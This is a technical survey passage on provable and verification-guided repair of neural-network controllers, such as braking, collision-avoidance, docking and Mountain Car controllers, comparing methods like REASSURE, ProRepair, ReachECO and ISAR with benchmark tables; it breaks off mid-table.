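Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves all the old weights unchanged and adds a small network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the region that needs repair. For a ReLU network, that region is the linear piece containing the failing input. The method first solves a linear program for the correction p_A(x), a linear function that makes every output on the piece acceptable and whose largest value there is as small as possible. It then builds a "support" network g_A(x), which equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it. For a piece defined by inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, with i from 1 to n, the support network is:

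g_A(x) = ReLU( Σᵢ s(bᵢ − aᵢx) − n + 1 ), where s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt)

The function s is 1 when an inequality holds and 0 when the input violates it by at least 1/γ. The engineer chooses γ, which sets how steeply the patch ends. The complete patch is:

h(x) = ReLU( p_A(x) + K·g_A(x) − K ) − ReLU( −p_A(x) + K·g_A(x) − K )

K is at least as large as any value p_A takes over the input space. The patch equals p_A where g_A = 1, and both terms are zero where g_A = 0.

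The braking controller needs at least 2 m/s² of braking between 13 and 15 m, and a constant correction of 2 m/s² works on both linear pieces. With γ = 10, the patched controller brakes 2 m/s² harder in that range. The extra braking fades out within 0.1 m on either side, and at 100 m the car coasts as before.

Fu and Li prove that this construction always finds a repair for a ReLU network. If γ is large enough, the patch changes nothing on pieces that do not touch the repaired one, and it does not make a correct neighbouring piece incorrect. No other repair that is linear on the piece has a smaller maximum change in output. This guarantee limits the change in the network's output, whereas the earlier methods minimise the change in its weights.

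Fu and Li compared REASSURE with Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled method on a HorizontalCAS network for aircraft collision avoidance. The specification required a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and the network violated it on 87 linear pieces. Both methods corrected all 87. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the decoupled method took 26 seconds and lowered it to 85.6%. Fu and Li also checked 79 correct pieces for aircraft approaching from the right. REASSURE broke none of these, while the decoupled method broke 4% to 8% of them when it repaired only 10 to 50 of the faulty pieces.

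Each patch adds parameters in proportion to the number of inputs times the piece's number of sides. The collision-avoidance pieces had only 3.28 sides on average, but pieces in larger networks can have many more. A large γ also gives the controller steep edges, which may make a later closed-loop proof harder.

### Moving the features instead of the last layer

ProRepair, the method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the final layers fixed and retrains the earlier ones so that a failing input's features move to values for which the final layers already give a correct output. The set of all such values is called the preimage of the correct outputs. In the first example, with weights (1, 1) and a limit of 2, the preimage contains every pair of features whose sum is at most 2.

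Computing the preimage exactly is intractable for large networks, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it. It starts with a box around the failing input's features and uses bound propagation to check whether every point in the box gives a correct output. If the check fails, it moves the centre to the point in the box where the violation estimated from the bounds is smallest, and checks again. With a radius of 0.1, a box centred at (1, 2) moves first to (0.9, 1.9) and reaches (0.4, 1.4) after six moves. The largest sum in that box is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the whole box is acceptable.

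Gradient descent then adjusts the earlier layers to move the failing input's features towards the centre of the box, and stops once the output is correct. A state with features (1, 4) keeps its output of 5 unless this training also moves its features. ProRepair does not prevent this, so it has no counterpart to REASSURE's guarantee about distant inputs.

To repair a whole region of inputs, ProRepair uses bound propagation to estimate the worst input in the region, and repairs that point if it does violate the required conditions. If it cannot yet prove the region correct, it splits the region in half and repeats the process on both parts. It splits along the input dimension with the highest product of range and estimated effect on the violated conditions. It stops when it has proved every part correct, or stops without a full proof if the number of parts exceeds 10,000.

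Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 networks from ACAS Xu, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, all of which violated the same safety property. It repaired all 36, in 1 to 21 seconds each. APRNN, a 2023 method by Tao and colleagues that edits the last few layers by linear programming, repaired eight. The training and test data for these networks are not public, so Ma and colleagues did not measure how the repairs affected accuracy.

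Each repair method was given 100 images of handwritten digits with one type of corruption, such as fog or blur. The repaired network was then tested on clean images and on other images with the same corruption. The table shows averages over 15 types of corruption for a network with six layers of 100 neurons. Every method corrected all the images it was given.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on other corrupted images | Time |
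|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
| Decoupled network (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |

REASSURE preserved the old behaviour perfectly but corrected almost nothing beyond the list. Each patch covers one linear piece, and a new corrupted image almost never falls into the same piece as a listed one. Ma and colleagues compare the result to a look-up table. A controller usually fails on whole regions of states, so an engineer using REASSURE would have to find every faulty piece first. ProRepair also corrected many unlisted images, with a small loss of accuracy, but its proof covers only the listed ones.

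ProRepair also scales better than APRNN to regions with more dimensions. APRNN has to constrain every corner of a region, and a 16-dimensional box has 65,536 corners. Repairing one such box took APRNN over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. On colour images, ProRepair repaired all 50 test regions with 20 dimensions and 41 of 50 with 160 dimensions, in about two seconds or less on average. Its verifier limits how far it scales, because loose bounds can make ProRepair keep splitting a region without ever reaching a proof.

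### Repairing a lattice controller without losing its safe set

The guarantees so far cover the network's outputs, not the system it controls. *Safe-by-Repair* also accounts for the system's dynamics. It corrects one counterexample, a state from which the next step is unsafe, while preserving an existing guarantee that the system is safe for the first T steps from a verified set of states.

The method requires a special architecture, the two-level lattice, in which the controller is a maximum of minimums of linear functions:

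π(x) = max over groups j of ( min over i in group j of ( wᵢ·x + bᵢ ) )

Limiting the earlier braking controller to 5 m/s² gives a simple lattice, max(0, min(5, 29 − 2p)). At 14 m, 29 − 2p equals 1, which is between 0 and 5, so that piece determines the action. Each linear piece in a lattice has its own weights, so the repair can look up exactly which ones produced the bad action. In an ordinary deep network, each piece depends on the weights of many neurons.

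The repair then solves two optimisation problems. The first finds the smallest change to the active function's weights that makes the next state safe. *Safe-by-Repair* assumes dynamics that are linear in the action, so for a fixed counterexample state, the next state is also linear in these weights. If the unsafe set lies on one side of a flat boundary, avoiding it is a single linear constraint.

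The second problem ensures that the repaired function still determines the action. The function must remain the smallest in its group, and every other group must contain at least one function with a lower value at the counterexample. For example, if the braking repair needed an output below zero, the constant 0 would determine the action instead, and this step would have to lower that constant as well. These conditions are linear because they compare values at one fixed state.

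The same linear function may also be active inside the verified set, so changing it could break the old guarantee. *Safe-by-Repair* prevents this by limiting the size of the weights. From any start in the verified set, the state after T steps lies within this distance of where it began:

β × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ)

β bounds the first movement, and L bounds how much each step can amplify the movement of the step before. Both grow with the size of the controller's weights. If this distance is smaller than the gap between the verified set and the unsafe set, the system cannot cross the gap in T steps. The resulting limits on the weights are convex, so both problems are convex, and a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a merely local one. But the conditions are stricter than necessary, so the solver may find no solution even when a safe repair exists.

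The only test used a simulated car moving at 0.3 m/s, with a controller made of 50 linear functions in 10 groups. The researchers corrupted 25 of the 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer into the unsafe region. The repair took 8.4 seconds, and the car then stayed safe for 50 simulated steps from the counterexample. No controller could have violated the preserved guarantee, because it covered only seven steps of 0.01 seconds, in which the car travels 2.1 cm, and the unsafe region was 3.25 m away. According to the published weights, the repair also changed the turning rate at the counterexample from about 0.5 to −9.9 radians per second, which is more than one and a half turns per second. The optimisation minimised the change in weights but did not limit the change in action.

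### Why one corrected step is not enough

*Safe-by-Repair* corrects the action taken immediately before a violation. That may be too late, as it is for the braking car once it has coasted to 9 m. Even the simulated steering car fits the one-step definition poorly, because a steering command changes the car's heading in the first step and its position only in the second.

Adding constraints for several steps would remove the linearity that makes these repairs tractable. At the first state, the features are fixed, so the action is linear in the last layer's weights. The second state depends on that action, so its features also depend on the weights, and multiplying them by the same weights makes the second action nonlinear in the weights. A corrected action can also take the system to a state that was not on the list, where the controller may make a different mistake.

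## Repair over several time steps with reachable sets

When a closed-loop proof fails, the verifier has already computed the sets of states leading up to the failure. A repair method can search those sets for an earlier point where a different action would have prevented the violation. Kresse and colleagues built their repair procedure, ReachECO, on this idea. ECO stands for "engineering change order", a small patch that chip designers apply to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

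### Controllers with one action per cell

ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into a finite grid of boxes, called policy cells, and takes the same action everywhere inside a cell. Each cell has only one braking rate, so the verifier can no longer pair the weakest braking with the closest distance, the pairing that caused the false alarm in the first section.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) describes how to give an ordinary neural network this property by adding an input layer that replaces each number with the interval that contains it, both during training and in use. The verifier can then find the action for each cell by running the network once, whatever the network's size or type. It needs to over-approximate only the system's dynamics.

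Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on differentiable weightless controllers, which Kresse and Lampert introduced in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) for devices with little computing power. Such a controller computes an action in four stages:

1. It compares each input with fixed thresholds and writes the results as bits. With thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 m, a distance of 12 m becomes 1, 1, 0.
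2. Layers of lookup tables process these bits. Each table typically reads six bits and returns one, so it stores 2⁶ = 64 answers.
3. For each output, such as the braking rate, it counts the ones among the final bits.
4. A last table converts each count into an action.

The thresholds create the grid, and the limited range of counts makes the set of actions finite. Table lookups have no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one, but the trained controller is exactly a Boolean circuit.

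This restricted design can reduce performance. Kresse and Lampert compared it with standard networks on five simulated robots that learn to walk, hop or run. Its median return was about the same or better on four, but on the fifth, HalfCheetah, it was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the standard network. An engineer who already has an ordinary ReLU network would also have to train a new controller before using ReachECO in this form.

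### From a failed box to an earlier action

The forward analysis keeps a list of boxes for each time step, with every box inside one policy cell. For a box B and an action a, it computes Post(B, a), which encloses all states at the next step, and Tube(B, a), which encloses all states on the way there. The action passes the safety check if:

Tube(B, a) ∩ U = ∅ and Post(B, a) ∩ L = ∅

U is the unsafe set. L contains the states that ReachECO has so far proved to be losing, given the actions it is allowed to use. At first, L may contain only the states in U.

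Suppose the braking car starts 14 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and its controller always coasts. A repair can choose any whole-number braking rate from 0 to 5 m/s². If every box is a single state, ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. Coasting takes the car to 9 m and then to 4 m. From there, every braking rate leads to a collision, so ReachECO adds this state to L and goes back one step.
2. At 9 m it looks for two safe steps in a row, enough to get past the failure. Braking fully twice leaves the car at 1.5 m and 5 m/s, still without a collision. ReachECO accepts this repair and resumes the forward analysis.
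3. The analysis fails again at 1.5 m, where even full braking is too weak. ReachECO goes back to 4.625 m and looks for two safe steps, then to 9 m and looks for three. Neither search succeeds.
4. At 14 m it needs four safe steps. Braking at 1 m/s² once and then fully three times leaves the car at 0.5 m and 2 m/s. One more step of full braking stops it 0.1 m from the obstacle.

The repair at 9 m was a mistake because the two-step search was too short to detect the collision that followed. The forward analysis found the collision, and ReachECO then searched further ahead from an earlier state.

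With real boxes, one action can lead to several successor boxes in different cells, and each of them needs its own safe continuation. For two steps, the search has to establish that:

there is an action a₀ that is safe from B₀, such that for every successor box B₁ there is an action a₁ that is safe from B₁

Longer searches continue this alternation. It resembles a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst successor.

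ReachECO adds a box to L once every available action leads only into L, then tries to prove the same for the box's whole policy cell. These additions shorten later searches. For example, once L contains the car's state at 9 m, the safety check immediately rejects coasting at 14 m. If L were the complete losing set from the start, looking one step ahead would always be enough.

To save time, the verifier merges boxes that fall into the same cell into one larger box. The larger box can contain states that the system never reaches, so merging can cause a false alarm. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it stops merging at that point and does not change the controller. When a tube appears to touch the unsafe set, ReachECO recomputes it in 100 time segments instead of 10, and counts this as a failure only if the new tube still touches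 the set. The bounds can still be too loose after both checks, so ReachECO may change a controller that was already safe.

### Choosing one action for every cell

Repairs for different failures can conflict. For example, a car in front of an obstacle may be able to escape only to the left from one box and only to the right from another box in the same cell. ReachECO therefore stores every safe continuation it finds for each failure, and a constraint solver chooses among them. The variable w(q, a) is 1 if cell q gets action a, and y(v) is 1 if the plan has to cover box v. The solver must satisfy four conditions:

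- Σₐ w(q, a) = 1 for every cell q, so each cell gets exactly one action.
- y(v) = 1 for the box where each stored search began.
- If y(v) = 1, the cell containing v gets one of the safe actions stored for v.
- If y(v) = 1 and that cell gets action a, then y(v′) = 1 for every box v′ that a leads to from v.

If no assignment works, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs back another step, where the system may have more options. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the initial states and cannot find a safe continuation or cannot combine the repairs.

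Among the valid assignments, the solver looks for the one with the smallest total change in output. After 60 seconds it accepts the best one found so far. This smallest-change problem is hard even without continuous dynamics. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) considers finite games in which a player tries to reach a goal using a strategy that fixes one move per position. Deciding whether a losing strategy can be made to win by changing at most k moves is NP-complete.

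The repair becomes a small circuit next to the original one:

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) · Δ_q, summed over the repaired cells q

Here π₀ is the original controller, Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. The controller already computes the bits needed for g_q. For example, a distance lies between 10 and 15 m when the 10 m bit is on and the 15 m bit is off. The patch looks up the correction while the original circuit runs, so it adds no delay. It also ends exactly at the cell boundary, whereas a REASSURE patch fades out over a short distance.

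### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO.

**Soundness.** Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe from every initial state for the chosen number of steps T. It is safe for all time if the forward analysis reached a point where further steps add no new states. These guarantees require Post and Tube to contain every state that the modelled system can reach, and ReachECO to recheck every time step that a repair affects. Kresse and colleagues disclose that generative AI tools helped them write the proofs and derive the Tube bounds, and that they reviewed this work.

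**Termination.** ReachECO always stops if the numbers of initial boxes, cells, repair actions and time steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. This is because each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many possible controllers. Counterexample-guided retraining, by contrast, can loop forever. However, this termination theorem gives no useful limit on the running time, because the number of possible controllers can be very large. In one of the experiments below, each of 40,000 cells could keep its action or take one of eight others, so there were 9^40,000 possible controllers.

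**Relative completeness.** Suppose some controller on the same grid passes the verifier's safety checks for T steps, including the check that it stays out of the final L. ReachECO then returns a certified repair, provided its search tries that controller's actions and the solver does not time out. It can still miss a safe controller that needs smaller cells, an action outside the search, or tighter bounds than the verifier can compute. An "unknown" result therefore does not prove that repair is impossible.

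### Adaptive cruise control

The first experiment used the cruise-control task from the earlier sections, for which the exact losing set is known. The state is the distance and the relative speed, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The benchmark is easier than real driving because the lead vehicle never changes speed and the car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times a road car's limit.

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. The initial set covered about 96% of the states within 100 m from which a closing car can still avoid a collision.

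Knowledge of the losing set greatly reduced the running time. With starting distances of up to 30 m, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO never expanded L. The average fell to 29 seconds when it expanded L during the search, 11 seconds when it started with a part of the losing set computed in advance, and 3 seconds with the exact losing set.

With starting distances of up to 100 m, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. ReachECO normally tried 11 actions per step, or about 285 billion sequences over 11 steps, so the general search was infeasible without the exact losing set. Restricting the search to full braking solved this problem. The restriction works because full braking is always the best way to avoid a collision in this task, but many tasks have no such action.

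The table compares these repairs with the retraining runs described earlier. The change in action is measured on a scale where the controller's output runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Original controller | Losing set given? | Certified? | Time | States changed | Mean change in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Weightless | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining on failures | Weightless | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
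| Retraining on failures | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Weightless | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU | No | No | 47 s (training only) | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The fairest comparison is between the methods that started from weightless controllers. Retraining changed the action in almost every state, and its mean change in action was nine times that of ReachECO. Part of this gap could come from the labels, because the retraining data paired every failure with full braking, while ReachECO could choose a milder action. But even when full braking was its only option, ReachECO changed the action in only 12.6% of states, so most of the difference in affected states probably comes from retraining itself, which adjusts tables that many states share.

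Before repair, the ReLU network crashed in 12.7% of runs, which made it safer than four of the five weightless controllers. A REASSURE patch changed only 1.2% of its states, but the verifier could not process the patched network.

Each collision incurs a 2,000-point penalty, so eliminating crashes accounts for much of the rise in mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The standard deviation between runs of the same controller also fell, from at least 1,930 to less than 50.

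### Docking and obstacle avoidance

Docking2D simulates a small spacecraft approaching a docking point, with two state variables for position and two for velocity. The speed limit falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m away to 0.2 m/s at the dock. No tool entered in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual verification competition, could certify the benchmark's full initial region. Kresse and colleagues used a larger region and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 one-second steps until it docked. ReachECO certified all three controllers they trained.

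| Controller | Safe runs from the verified region before repair | Cells changed | Time | Lookup tables added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 min | 50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 min | 0 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min | 6,415 |

The third controller failed in almost a quarter of runs, but its repair changed less than 0.001% of its cells. Its mean reward rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.06. The patch still added 6,415 lookup tables to a controller that had 6,878. Patching every cell from which the spacecraft could break the speed limit, including cells it never reached, would have taken at least 120,000 lookup tables.

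The second controller passed without changes, but its certificate covers only the verified region. When Kresse and colleagues started it outside that region, on a circle 130 m from the dock, it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs.

Although the flights were long, only 21 of the repair searches extended two steps ahead, and the rest extended one. A spacecraft about to exceed the speed limit can usually slow down enough with its next thrust, whereas a car may have to start braking many steps before it would collide. The difficulty of the search therefore depends more on how early the mistake occurs before the violation than on how long the system runs.

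In Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The controller, discussed in the first section, had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but could not be certified. ReachECO changed its steering in 39 of 40,000 cells and obtained a proof after 42 seconds. It ran 1,358 one-step searches, 88 two-step searches and seven three-step searches.

### Limits of the method

The systems in these experiments have only two or four state variables. With 20 intervals per variable, a grid has 160,000 cells for four variables and more than 10 trillion for ten. ReachECO examines only the cells that the forward analysis reaches, but the number of boxes can still grow quickly. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more variables the most important remaining challenge. Weightless controllers can already control a simulated humanoid robot, so verification and search limit scaling more than the controllers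 do.

The bounds on the dynamics are also coarse. Kresse and colleagues chose simple box calculations that run fast on a graphics processor and derived them separately for each benchmark. A new system needs its own calculations, and loose bounds can cause unnecessary repairs or an "unknown" result. The three models contain no sensor noise or random disturbances, so the certificates do not cover these.

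### Other repairs that look beyond the next step

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) also divides the state space into cells and changes the action in some of them, but it uses simulation instead of a verifier. Starting from a single failed run, the method tries random assignments of actions to cells until one succeeds in simulation, then moves each action back towards the original as far as possible while the run still succeeds. If 3,838 random assignments in a row fail, Lu and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 would work.

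One test of this repair used a Mountain Car controller that failed to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. The repair succeeded and changed 153 of 252 cells. A run of at most 110 steps can visit at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of these changes were unnecessary for that run. ReachECO avoids such unnecessary changes by undoing those in cells that the repaired controller never visits. The guarantee for Mountain Car covers only the one initial state used in the simulation.

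Simulating every candidate repair takes time. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes replacing these simulations with a safety critic, a model that learns to predict how safe an action will be. The method repairs the controller and the critic together and can use any verifier to search for remaining failures. The paper includes no experiments.

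A verifier can also determine where a controller needs supervision. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the verifier divides the input space into regions it can prove safe and regions that may be unsafe. The controller runs alone in the safe regions. In the others, a shield checks each action and overrides it if necessary. This greatly reduces the computation needed for shielding, but the shield still has to run during operation. ReachECO computes the replacement actions in advance and stores them in the controller.

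For larger systems, learned estimates can replace verified sets, at the cost of the formal guarantee. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original driving controller unchanged and train a second network to correct its actions. They first estimate the feasible set F, which contains the states from which the original controller stays safe forever. The correction is meant to bring the car back into F as quickly as possible, after which the original controller takes over again. A function G measures how quickly the car can return from a state s:

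- G(s) = 1 if s is in F
- G(s) = 0 if s is unsafe
- G(s) = β × the highest value of G that any action can reach in the next step, otherwise

The constant β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a state two steps away from F has the value 0.81, and a state that cannot return safely has the value 0. This target, a safe return to F, is narrower than ReachECO's, which accepts any safe continuation. In a test with a motorway on-ramp, some states had a safe way to continue but no way back to F, so the method did not try to repair them.

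Guan and Li prove that, if the sets are exact, the corrected controller stays safe whenever a disturbance leaves the car in F or in a state that can return to F. In practice, neural networks estimate both F and G, so the proof does not apply to the trained system. Guan and Li tested the trained system in 1,708 simulated scenarios based on recorded city driving and compared it with reinforcement learning that updated the whole original network.

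| Controller | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios that stayed safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| With learned corrections | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Retrained by reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 726 |

Both methods repaired a similar number of scenarios, but retraining made 593 previously safe ones unsafe and tripled the total number of failures. Both methods trained only on scenarios in which the original controller had failed, which put retraining at a disadvantage because it had no examples of good driving to preserve. The other method kept the original network fixed and applied its corrections only 1.2% of the time in scenarios that were already safe.

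## Keeping the behaviour that already worked

Retraining Guan and Li's driving network broke far more scenarios than it repaired. Any repair that adjusts shared weights can cause this kind of damage. The Mountain Car controller of Lu and colleagues, for example, has only 337 weights and biases, and the same ones determine its actions from every starting state.

A small change Δθ in the weights changes a trajectory's robustness score by about g · Δθ, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Suppose a network has two weights, a failing trajectory has the gradient (2, 1), and a successful one has (−1, 1). The step (0.2, 0.1) follows the first gradient and raises the failing score by 0.5, but it lowers the successful score by 0.1. If the successful trajectory had a margin of only 0.05, it fails after this step. The step (0.05, 0.1) would have improved both scores. With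 thousands of trajectories to protect, such a step is much harder to find and may not exist.

A similar effect, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs in continual learning, which trains one model on a sequence of tasks. Training on a new task lowers performance on earlier ones. Lu and colleagues point out that continual learning moves a model from one domain to another, while repair improves it within a single domain. They leave open whether repair can be treated as a form of domain adaptation.

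Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this explanation in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*. They retrained the underwater vehicle's controller by reinforcement learning, starting only from failing initial states. Those states lay towards one corner of the initial set, and the controller lost previously verified regions in the opposite corner.

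### Repair with Preservation

The repair problem in the first section requires safety from every initial state and minimises the change to the controller. Lu and colleagues' Repair with Preservation problem instead makes preservation the constraint and further repairs the objective:

maximise over π′: the volume of { s in F(π) : ρ(s, π′) ≥ 0 }

subject to: S(π) ⊆ S(π′)

S(π) contains the initial states from which controller π succeeds, F(π) contains the others, and ρ(s, π′) is the robustness score of the new controller's trajectory from s. The constraint requires only that the new controller still succeed from every state in S(π), so it may take completely different actions from those states. The original controller always satisfies the constraint, so at worst the repair changes nothing, and a permitted solution exists even if some initial states lie in the losing set.

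No one can compute S(π) exactly for most systems, so Lu and colleagues divide the initial set into small regions. They protect a region if a sound verifier has proved it safe, and the repaired controller must pass the verifier there again. A region needs repair if at least one of 100 sampled states fails, and it counts as repaired once none of them does. Passing this sampling test is weaker evidence than a proof, because if 3% of a region's states still failed, 100 random samples would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

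### How ISAR searches for a repair

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on every region and simulate 100 sampled states in each.
2. Sort the failing regions by average robustness and start with the highest, which is probably the easiest to repair.
3. Search for new weights that raise the scores of that region's failing samples without making any protected sample fail.
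4. Simulate the other failing regions again, because one repair often fixes several. Add every repaired region to the protected set.
5. Repeat until no failing regions remain or progress stalls, then run the verifier on all regions again.

The search in step 3 maximises an "energy":

E(θ) = mean of ρ over the failing samples + λ × mean of log ρ over the protected samples

The logarithm acts as a barrier. Reducing a protected score from 2 to 1 adds the same penalty as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1, and the penalty grows without limit as the score approaches zero. In practice, ISAR caps the penalty because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. A larger λ gives protection more weight relative to repair.

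Simulated annealing adds random noise to all the weights and compares the energy before and after. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a drop of size d with probability exp(−d/τ) so that it can leave a local optimum. The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls by 5% at each of 100 iterations, so the search explores widely at first and then accepts drops less often. Because the energy is an average, gains elsewhere could offset the failure of one protected sample. ISAR therefore also rejects any candidate with a negative score on a protected sample.

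These checks cover only samples, so a protected region can still fail the final verification. Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or adjusting λ if this happens, but it did not happen in their experiments. Running the verifier during the search would be too slow, because the verifier took about 33 minutes per region on Mountain Car, or more than 20 days of processor time for one pass over all 900 regions.

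### Results on the two systems

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on the underwater vehicle and Mountain Car from the first section. "Undecided" regions are again those with neither a proof nor a sampled failure.

| System and controller | Verified | Undecided | Failing | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
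| Annealing without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Mountain Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Annealing without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |

ISAR kept every verified region on both systems. Replacing annealing with gradient steps repaired nothing on either system.

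On the underwater vehicle, protection did not reduce the number of repairs. On Mountain Car, it saved 29 verified regions but left unrepaired 66 failing regions that the unprotected search had fixed. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so from many starts it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Lu and colleagues attribute the harder trade-off to the car needing control that varies more between starts. Some failing regions may also lie in the losing set, so the percentages don't show how close ISAR came to the best possible repair.

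On the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions are supported by samples but not by proof. On Mountain Car, the verifier may have proved up to 103 of the 123 repaired regions.

Protection also slows repair, because ISAR must simulate the protected samples for every candidate. Repair took 1,560 seconds on the underwater vehicle and 360 seconds on Mountain Car, compared with 27 and 15 seconds without protection. The computation grows with the square of the number of regions.

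The 2025 journal version adds comparisons with other repair methods. With the reinforcement learning algorithm A2C, STLGym repaired 81.3% of the vehicle's failing regions, but some previously verified regions were no longer verified. With another algorithm, SAC, it barely changed the vehicle's controller. On Mountain Car, STLGym with SAC repaired 23.9% of failing regions, slightly more than ISAR, but 89.1% of the previously verified regions were no longer verified.

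Lu and colleagues also trained networks in two ways on corrected runs from a model predictive controller, which plans each action by optimising over a model of the dynamics. One method changed only the last layer, and the other retrained the whole network. Neither lost a verified region on the underwater vehicle, though both repaired fewer regions than ISAR. On Mountain Car, they repaired 4.8% and 6.7% of failing regions and lost about 90% of verified regions.

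The Mountain Car comparison is weak evidence against these two methods. The planner corrected only two runs, which gave 220 training examples. The reported data also conflict. Only 827 of the 9,000 sampled starts succeeded before repair, but with ten starts per region, the 366 verified regions alone should have contributed 3,660 successes.

### Safe states that ISAR does not protect

The Repair with Preservation problem requires protecting every successful state, but ISAR protects only the regions that pass the verifier and those it has already repaired. Because the verifier is incomplete, it may fail to prove that many safe regions are safe. The undecided regions, which made up almost half of the total on the underwater vehicle, had no protection at the start. Successful states inside a failing region are also unprotected until ISAR has repaired the whole region.

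The published counts suggest that this gap mattered on Mountain Car. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should leave 400, but 410 failed afterwards. All the verified regions stayed verified, so the ten new failures must come from the 11 undecided regions. Lu and colleagues do not discuss these failures, and the journal version states that ISAR preserved all the correct sampled states, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. On the underwater vehicle, the same calculation gives no new failures among the 963 undecided regions.

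ISAR could also protect the samples in undecided regions. It already protects newly repaired regions on the same evidence, which is that 100 samples produced no failure, and Lu and colleagues note that users can choose their own criteria for protection. On the underwater vehicle, this would raise the initial number of protected regions from 141 to 1,104, and checking each candidate would take almost eight times as much computation.

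### Staying close to the original actions

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) defines preservation in terms of the controller's actions. The method starts with a learned controller paired with a safety controller, which uses a model to check whether each proposed action leaves a safe way to continue for the next T steps. If not, the safety controller substitutes another action.

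The simplest repair trains the network on runs in which it is paired with the safety controller, until the safety controller no longer intervenes. But an override only has to be safe, so even a network that copied the overrides perfectly could perform worse than the original. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on this loss of performance that grows with the square of the number of steps. The bound is loose, because a run without overrides is identical to the original run, so the average loss can't exceed the share of runs with an override times the largest possible loss in one run.

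Minimally deviating policy repair adds an objective:

minimise over θ: the average difference between π_θ(x) and π₀(x) over the states x that π_θ visits

subject to: the safety controller accepts π_θ(x) in every state x

Here π₀ is the original controller and π_θ the repaired one. The difficulty is that the objective depends on the network's weights, while the safety condition applies to the states that the system visits. Zhou and colleagues connect the two with a linear approximation:

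δu ≈ (∂π/∂x) δx + (∂π/∂θ) δθ

The method starts from safe runs of the simply repaired controller. It searches for small changes to their states and actions that bring the controller closer to π₀, obey a linearised model of the dynamics and keep every state safe. The change in action, δu, comes partly from the changed state and partly from the changed weights. Training on the adjusted runs gives a new controller, and the process repeats until its difference from π₀ stops shrinking.

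Zhou and colleagues compared simple repair with minimally deviating repair on a Mountain Car task with a speed limit at the hilltop. The original controller broke the limit in every plotted run and took 83.8 steps on average. Simple repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, while minimally deviating repair raised it to only 84.9 and met the limit in every run.

A second test used a simulated roundabout with a patch of ice. The original controller skidded out of its lane and did not return within the required five seconds.

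| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
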